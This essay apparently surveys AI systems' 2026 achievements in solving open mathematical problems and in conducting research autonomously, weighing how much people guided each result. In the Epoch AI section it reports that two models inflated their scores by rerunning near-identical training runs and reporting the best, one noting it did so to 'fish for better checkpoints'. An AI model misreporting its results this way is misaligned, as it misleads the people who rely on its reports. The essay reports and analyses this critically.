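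Go programs show how much a system can discover by learning from rewards. In Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls a move by AlphaGo in 2016 so unconventional that professional players thought the operator had made a mistake. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some for new ones that top players now study. But AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Every game had a winner, so it received a useful signal even when both sides played badly, whereas a model that fails every attempt at a proof gets none.

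The models in these language experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and those of Zhang, Neubig and Yue had only 100 million. The experiments show how the training works, but not what the largest systems can achieve. Attempts at open problems provide better evidence of that.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or its speed can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the speed can become infinite, or "blow up", when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

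The institute's statement of the problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff gave the opposing versions to separate groups of agents, so nobody had to know in advance which answer was right. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

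People at OpenAI made several decisions that shaped the search. They also gave the agents some easier problems, including whether solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. Later it used its coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, which seems fair.

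The agents' own contribution was to construct the flow, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. As it speeds up, the terms in the equations that describe its motion grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. Finding the flow took about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

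The general approach already existed. Most experts omitted the outside force from the equations because they assumed it made no difference to whether a flow blows up. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* recounts how the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that the force might be the way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent about a year on this approach with the help of language models, and on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can blow up under an outside force.

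Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, as Live Science reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). OpenAI says it started after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It said at first that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

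The dispute affects how much of the search to credit to the agents. A hint about the method would have left them much less to find. Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour encouraged the company to use a lot of computing power on problems that had been unsolved for decades.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This is a stronger result, and mathematicians who had long worked on the problem guided the AI towards it.

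### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood series of exceptions. The positions of these points determine how regularly the prime numbers occur.

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude built on several decades of their work to raise this lower bound to 67.2%.

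Alpöge announced a complete proof, found with Claude, on 20 November. People had stated the hypothesis 167 years earlier, and Alpöge chose the approach, which imitates Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related but easier problem. He looked for a way to transfer a key part of that argument to the whole numbers, and found a simplified setting in which two different ideas worked together. He says that Claude got far ahead of him near the end and handled some mathematics outside his expertise. At one point a sum of X terms required repeating a construction, and Claude suggested repeating it about √X times, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

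The published proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 of its files passed the checks, including one by a second, independently written checker. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version, also made with Claude, of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Much of the first proof must therefore have been unnecessary.

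Computers confirmed the proof well before any person understood it. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but the version of 22 November still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove. Mathematicians are still reading a separate 900-page draft proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote it without AI. If this proof is correct, a human working alone could also solve the problem.

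### Algorithms, physics and curves

On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in linear programming. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), a blog post by Sophie Huiberts, calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. Linear programming is finding the best plan when the costs and limits are all simple sums, such as how much of each product a factory should make. Earlier methods either could become extremely slow on some problems or took a number of steps that depended on how many digits the figures had. The AI found an efficient method that avoids both faults.

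The other result disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The conjecture was that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners. Some shapes have corners that are extremely far apart along the edges, so the simplex method, which moves along edges from corner to corner, cannot be fast from every starting point. Lean confirmed the proof.

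In both cases mathematicians had stated long ago what would count as a solution, and the AI supplied the algorithm and the counterexample.

A day earlier, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. A method that was equally fast but used random choices had existed since the 1990s, and the best previous method without them was only very slightly slower, so researchers knew exactly what was missing. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas entirely, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked, simplified and clarified the result.

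In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 theoretical physics calculations from unpublished research, and it got the right final answer to 49. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and the model did them for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found errors in the human solutions. With only 50 questions, the model's true success rate on such problems could be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%.

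But physicists had already decided what to calculate and made sure that each question had a definite answer. The test therefore did not include choosing the approximation or quantity that makes a problem calculable, which is often a large part of theoretical physics.

AI-assisted searches for unusual elliptic curves have broken a record without a new method. Elliptic curves are curves such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and mathematicians want to know how many of their points have coordinates that are fractions. A curve's *rank* is the number of independent points of infinite order needed, together with finitely many others, to generate all of these points by a standard geometric rule. Between August and November 2026, the searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), they used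 a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. They did not settle whether ranks have an upper limit, a question that no single curve could settle.

### What is left of the third premise

The third premise, that current machine learning cannot explore the research space, is now false for questions that people have stated exactly and whose answers a computer can check. AI systems have found proofs, algorithms and counterexamples that experts had sought for decades, in spaces far too large to search item by item.

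People mostly hear about the successes, so this doesn't mean that AI can answer every such question. OpenAI's agents tried all the open prize problems in September, and several were still open in late November. One was P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. But OpenAI had moved the agents to Navier–Stokes after a few days, so this was not a thorough test of the other problems.

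People also pick problems that look promising. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem.

The evidence is thinner where no automatic check exists. Falck and colleagues trained a model called Faraday to repeat experiments from published papers. They removed one results figure from each paper and gave the model an hour and part of one processor to reproduce the finding, on a smaller scale if necessary. A language model scored the work against a list of criteria, including whether the experiment tested the claim and whether the model had cheated. On papers about AI in the sciences, a type it had not trained on, Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and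 GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks.

So reward training can work with a judge in place of an exact check, although the average improvement was only 6% to 8%. Rankings by 20 human experts supported the judge's scores. The papers had supplied the questions and described the methods, and the judge could compare the results with the published figure, which an original experiment would not have.

### New concepts and smaller questions

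It is harder to say whether the AI systems had to invent new concepts. In March 2026, Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. The proof seems to fit the second description better. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell.

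Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, partly by file name, so the exact numbers mean little. But the result fits what mathematicians have told him, that proofs found with AI tend to draw on more fields than human proofs do.

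Zador compares the proof to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching further than any person could. This comparison probably understates the achievement, because Claude could not have tried every chain of statements in 12 fields and so must have had good judgement about which ones to pursue. People have also made many of their discoveries by combining familiar ideas from distant fields, and the small-model experiments suggest that reward training can improve a model's ability to combine skills it already has.

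Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains new ideas that will help elsewhere. One sign that it does would be mathematicians naming some of its constructions and using them on other problems, as Go players did with AlphaGo Zero's openings. This may take years. Some mathematicians call such proofs sterile because they settle a question without helping anyone understand it.

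The systems clearly did pose smaller questions of their own. In August, Claude agents wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic says that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, offered some encouragement and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents decided which intermediate statements to prove, checked one another's wording of them and wrote the proofs. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the theorem was already known to be provable. But Claude had no finished proof to follow when it could not prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned instead to the share of zeros on the critical line.

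People more often supplied the largest intermediate steps. OpenAI's staff chose the Euler problem that prepared the way for Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge found the simplified setting for the Riemann proof.

An intermediate question is also easier to judge than a free-standing one. A statement is worth proving if it helps prove the theorem, and an agent can often find out within hours whether it does. An agent with no target theorem needs another way to judge its questions.

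## What AI systems achieve when they must find the question themselves

An agent with no theorem to prove can judge its questions by checking them against a list of criteria, searching for earlier answers, or having another model evaluate them. Developers have built these methods into systems that go from an idea to a finished paper.

### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and university researchers in Britain and Canada built the best known of these systems, The AI Scientist. It does machine learning research, where every experiment can run on a computer. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe four phases:

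1. A language model builds up a collection of ideas within a subfield that the user has chosen. For each idea it writes a title, a reason to find it interesting and a plan of experiments. It then searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. The system writes code and runs the experiments. It first gets a simple version working, then tunes the settings, carries out the main plan, and finally removes parts of its method to see which ones mattered. It tries many variations at each stage, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next.
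3. It writes the paper from the notes it took after each experiment, and goes through 20 rounds of looking for work to cite.
4. An "Automated Reviewer" combines five reviews by a language model into a decision to accept or reject the paper.

(In a more guided version, people also supply working code to start from.)

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 papers they were judging, but not which ones. One scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two did not score high enough to be accepted.

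The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team thought none of its own papers was good enough for the main conference. Yamada and colleagues list naive or undeveloped ideas among the system's common faults, along with incorrect code and invented citations. The models they used are now old. When they compared models of different ages, the Automated Reviewer rated the newer models' papers higher.

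People also made some of the important choices. They picked the workshop and gave the system its theme, the limitations of deep learning. They selected the most promising outputs at every stage, then chose the three papers because they fit the theme, had working code and were formatted correctly. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost. Someone or something would then have had to find those three among the rest.

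The Automated Reviewer could do this in principle. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions on 2025 papers with those of the conference, and report that it did about as well as a second committee of human reviewers had done in an earlier experiment at another conference. But its mistakes were of a different kind:

| | Share it accepts of papers the conference accepted | Share it accepts of papers the conference rejected |
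|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 48% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer | 83% | 52% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 machine-written papers deserve to be published. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of them and 468 of the other 900, so only about 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. The human committee would accept 48 of the good papers and 153 of the others, so about 24% of the papers it accepted would be good. A system that relied on its own reviewer to choose what to publish would therefore publish mostly weak papers, unless most of what it wrote was already good.

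### Setting the area in a sentence

Fujimura distinguishes between setting the research area, choosing a specific question within it, and selecting which results to show. The AI Scientist's developers set the research area themselves and took a large part in selecting the results. In Fujimura's system, a person describes the area in one or two sentences, a coding agent writes candidate questions and picks one, and Fujimura reports every run of the final version.

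The system took 13 development runs to build, and the instructions changed between them. The table shows four of these runs.

| What the instructions said about the area | What most candidate questions were about | What the agent studied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mathematics (2 of 2) | A version of the birthday problem, about shared birthdays |
| Computer science, for future AI research agents to read | The behaviour of AI models and the practice of research (16 of 19) | Whether AI agents check their work less when the results support their hypothesis |
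| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners to read | Computer systems (11 of 15) | Ranking the results of document searches |
| No field, with a hint to work on societal problems | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Measuring PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in drinking water |

With no area at all, the agent thought of two questions and finished its study in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours.

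These runs were not controlled comparisons, because the model and other parts of the instructions often changed between them. A change of model can't explain the shift from questions about computer systems to questions about society, since GPT-6.1 Sol wrote both. But the hint about societal problems may not be the only cause, because when Fujimura added it, the new instructions also named different readers and told the agent not to take its topics from the limits on its own run.

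The reason for that last instruction was that 7 of the 15 candidates in the run just before were about compression, storage and similar things that the run was short of. Seven of the candidates also matched ones from the run before that, although the agent could not see them. When the area stayed nearly the same, the model tended to propose the same ideas again, much as the agents in the quantum physics laboratory did.

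The choice of model could also affect the subject. When given the later instructions, which were in Japanese, Claude Opus 5.5 based 14 of its 15 candidates on Japanese institutions and data, while GPT-6.1 Sol based none of its candidates on them.

### Five questions that an agent chose

To get away from questions the model produced from memory, Fujimura made the agent start from technology. It had to list at least six technologies that had first become possible around 2024 or later, work out what each one made possible, and look for people outside computer science who had been unable to judge something without it. The agent then wrote at least 12 questions and put each through six checks:

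- Does the study need the new technology, or is the technology just decoration?
- Has anyone already applied this technology, or an older method, to the same problem?
- Does the main result simply follow from definitions or from the way the data came about?
- Is there public information against which to check any judgements the AI makes?
- Can the agent actually use the technology, or its published outputs?
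- Which decision would each possible answer change, and in which direction?

The third check is meant to exclude questions whose answers are predictable, and the final one resembles Ronald Howard's idea of valuing information by the decisions it improves. The agent then scored the surviving questions on qualities such as impact and novelty, had another model criticise the top five, and picked the one with the highest total. It did all the checking and scoring itself, and nothing forced it to be strict.

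In the five final runs, the agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health and energy to cultural heritage. All of them concerned society or the environment, as the instructions had hinted. Choosing a question took between 33 and 72 minutes. The five papers were about:

- detecting changes in American tree cover from satellite data;
- how much published weather forecasts reveal about the chance of several places being too hot at once;
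- where to collect data on the changing variety of Swiss crops;
- how to train a program to find small wetlands;
- whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water conditions.

These are real questions, but the agents explored a narrower range than the nine fields suggest. Four of the five studies used the same kind of satellite data, and the last two used the same inventory of American wetlands. In all five runs, the agent's first "obvious" idea was about heat. Fujimura attributes this partly to the checks, since few new technologies come with public outputs and public data to test them against. In one run, the question with the second-highest score was whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped that question because it could not get the software.

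The agents did the work competently, and another AI model that re-ran each study reproduced the reported numbers. That model found more fault with the agents' interpretations of their results. In the last wetland study, for example, shuffled data changed the outcome as much as the real data did, which suggests that the satellite information may have contributed nothing. The first draft presented the change as a gain, but after the review the agent wrote that it had not established any benefit. In the Swiss study, revisiting the same places gave smaller errors than visiting new ones, but predicting no change gave even smaller errors.

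Only AI models have judged the final papers so far. In 20 reviews by two models, the average overall scores were 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. One model rated every paper good enough for a workshop, while the other gave a clear yes in only three of its ten reviews. Neither rated any paper clearly good enough for the main programme of a top conference. Their average novelty scores were 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. Bao and colleagues found that models tend to rate research ideas generously, so these modest scores are more informative than the favourable workshop ratings.

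Five runs with one research model are a small sample, and Fujimura had seen the results of three other runs before deciding to count the first. Claude Opus 5.5 managed the project and drafted the paper about it, though Fujimura reviewed the text and directed the revisions. Fujimura concludes that the weakest point is still choosing a question whose answer matters and that the study's design doesn't settle.

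### When people pose the problem but leave the approach open

An autonomous agent may write a poor paper because it chose a poor question or because it did poor work on a good one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the second possibility by giving agents good questions. Researchers supplied a central question from each of two machine learning papers they had written but not yet made public, so the agents could not find the answers online. The researchers gave no hints about promising approaches, and later reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

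One question was whether a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, consists of separate traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models can become less accurate when new data differ from the old. The alarm had to detect the loss of accuracy without access to the right answers, and stay silent when the differences did not reduce accuracy.

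For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models, powerful processors and web access. The human authors gave its two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in an endless series of errors. The human authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

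But the agents gave up on these hypotheses too easily, often after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the alarm dropped six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's inner workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

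An AI reviewer that saw only the agents' drafts never recommended accepting them, and it noticed many of the faults that the human authors did. The agents responded to its reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. These results might mean that models can already judge research better than they can do it, in which case developers could use such reviews as a reward in training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

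A repeat of the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software ran into most of the same problems. This agent spent all its credit in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

The study used only two questions, and the human authors knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced how they designed the test. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. However, the agents' own reviewer also thought the papers should be rejected, so human prejudice is an unlikely explanation for the result.

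*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI judged results by a measurement instead of reviews. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training a language model. It compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO or could use the internet.

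On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. At equal running times, the part of the method that counted achieved 15%, and the model seems to have copied that part from existing methods. According to Owen's longer report of the same title (2026), Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no useful improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best scores, although both noted in their records that this would inflate them. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 points above the average by chance alone.

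By contrast, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, possibly because they had no single score to raise.

Newer models did better, but their training data probably included descriptions of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without citing a source for the idea. Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the original paper. None of these attempts matched the human result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

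This seems to conflict with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents could do all the engineering. The two results are compatible if getting an experiment to run is easier than getting a delicate method to work. When a delicate method gives a bad result, a researcher has to decide whether the idea or the attempt was at fault. Fable 5.1 blamed the idea behind a method that works, and the agents with the alarm may have made the same mistake.

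Comparing the models with SDPO is also rather unfair, because Epoch AI chose SDPO for its success, and most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail too. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same problem and processor time as the models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception and flattery. Public tests for these behaviours already existed, and an agent could train the model for about half an hour and see the new scores. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

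These agents also used Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose two papers the human authors rejected. The tasks differed in other ways, and eight hours is much less than the months that go into a conference paper. But the contrast fits the idea that agents can find an approach by themselves when they get a score every half hour, but struggle when they have to decide what would count as an answer.

### A CRISPR-like system in the DNA of viruses

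In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in biology for which nobody had posed a specific question. The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), points out that several revolutions in biology began when a scientist noticed something odd. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as a strange repeated sequence in the DNA of certain bacteria. Anthropic had set up a biology group that spring to see whether AI could make such discoveries more systematically.

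*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses, which led to a new system of enzymes. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted the repeats "by eye", without a program designed to look for them. Some of the students with the toy tank found its rule in a similar way, by looking at what happened first and forming a hypothesis afterwards.

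Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a team there had been sharing its unpublished research with Claude, and that the new finding matched its work. Mestre called the two "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that the company had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

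How much we can learn about Claude's judgement from the discovery depends on who is right. If people pointed the agents towards this kind of system, they deserve most of the credit for choosing it. If the agents chose it on their own, they picked something that specialists had independently thought worth studying, which would be quite good evidence of research taste. A full record of what the scientists told the agents would help settle this.

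Even on Anthropic's account, people chose the research area by deciding to look for unfamiliar enzymes in DNA databases. The find also looked promising because it resembled CRISPR, which biologists already knew was important. An equally important system that resembled nothing familiar would have been harder to recognise. As of early October, nobody knew what the new enzymes do, and it could take biologists years to find out whether they matter.

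### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Fujimura's agents kept going back to the same well-documented data, and human scientists who use AI may be doing something similar. In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million natural science papers, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations. But as a group, papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

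They measured this by using an embedding model, as Bao and colleagues did for hypotheses, to compare how widely the two groups of papers were spread. They used "AI" to mean machine learning in general, including methods much older than chatbots, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when a language model suggests the questions.

A difference of less than 5% is also small, and the study can't show that AI caused it. Scientists who already work on popular topics with plenty of data may be more likely to turn to AI. The most likely explanation is a mixture of the two, since methods that learn from data work best where there is a lot of it, which gives people who want to use them a reason to move to those topics. Physics World reports one remedy, which is to encourage scientists to collect new types of data from areas they could not reach before, instead of only getting better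 at analysing the data they have.

### Who supplies the question when scientists use ChatGPT

Few scientists hand over a whole project to an agent, but many now discuss their ideas with a chatbot. In Liao and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, 68% of the scientists had used it to develop research ideas, counting only those who had sent at least three messages of this kind. The Chinese news site Ifeng gives a breakdown of these messages:

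| What the scientist did | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Asked for an existing idea to be refined | about 36% |
| Brought a specific question to work on | about 35% |
| Asked ChatGPT to propose research questions | about 23% |
| Could not be classified | about 6% |

Scientists supplied the question or idea in about 70% of cases. Those still exploring directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, but once they were developing a specific question, they usually brought their own and asked ChatGPT to improve or assess it.

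This is almost the reverse of Fujimura's arrangement, in which a person sets the area and the machine chooses the question. If models tend to suggest the same few directions to everybody, they could strongly influence what science covers even though people write most of the final questions. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, similarly warns in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) that using AI to think of new research could concentrate work on the same popular topics.

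The scientists in the study signed up for a free ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most. OpenAI employed or paid all three authors. To protect the scientists' privacy, a program sorted the messages and nobody read them, so nobody could check whether it sorted them correctly. The difference between refining an idea and proposing one can be slight, because a suggestion ChatGPT makes while refining a question may turn it into a different one.

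Message counts also don't show which ideas the scientists went on to use. A promising suggestion may still join the growing backlog of untested hypotheses that scientists described to Codreanu and colleagues. According to 许's summary of a report in *Nature*, Liao considers it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers and how much influence they then have.
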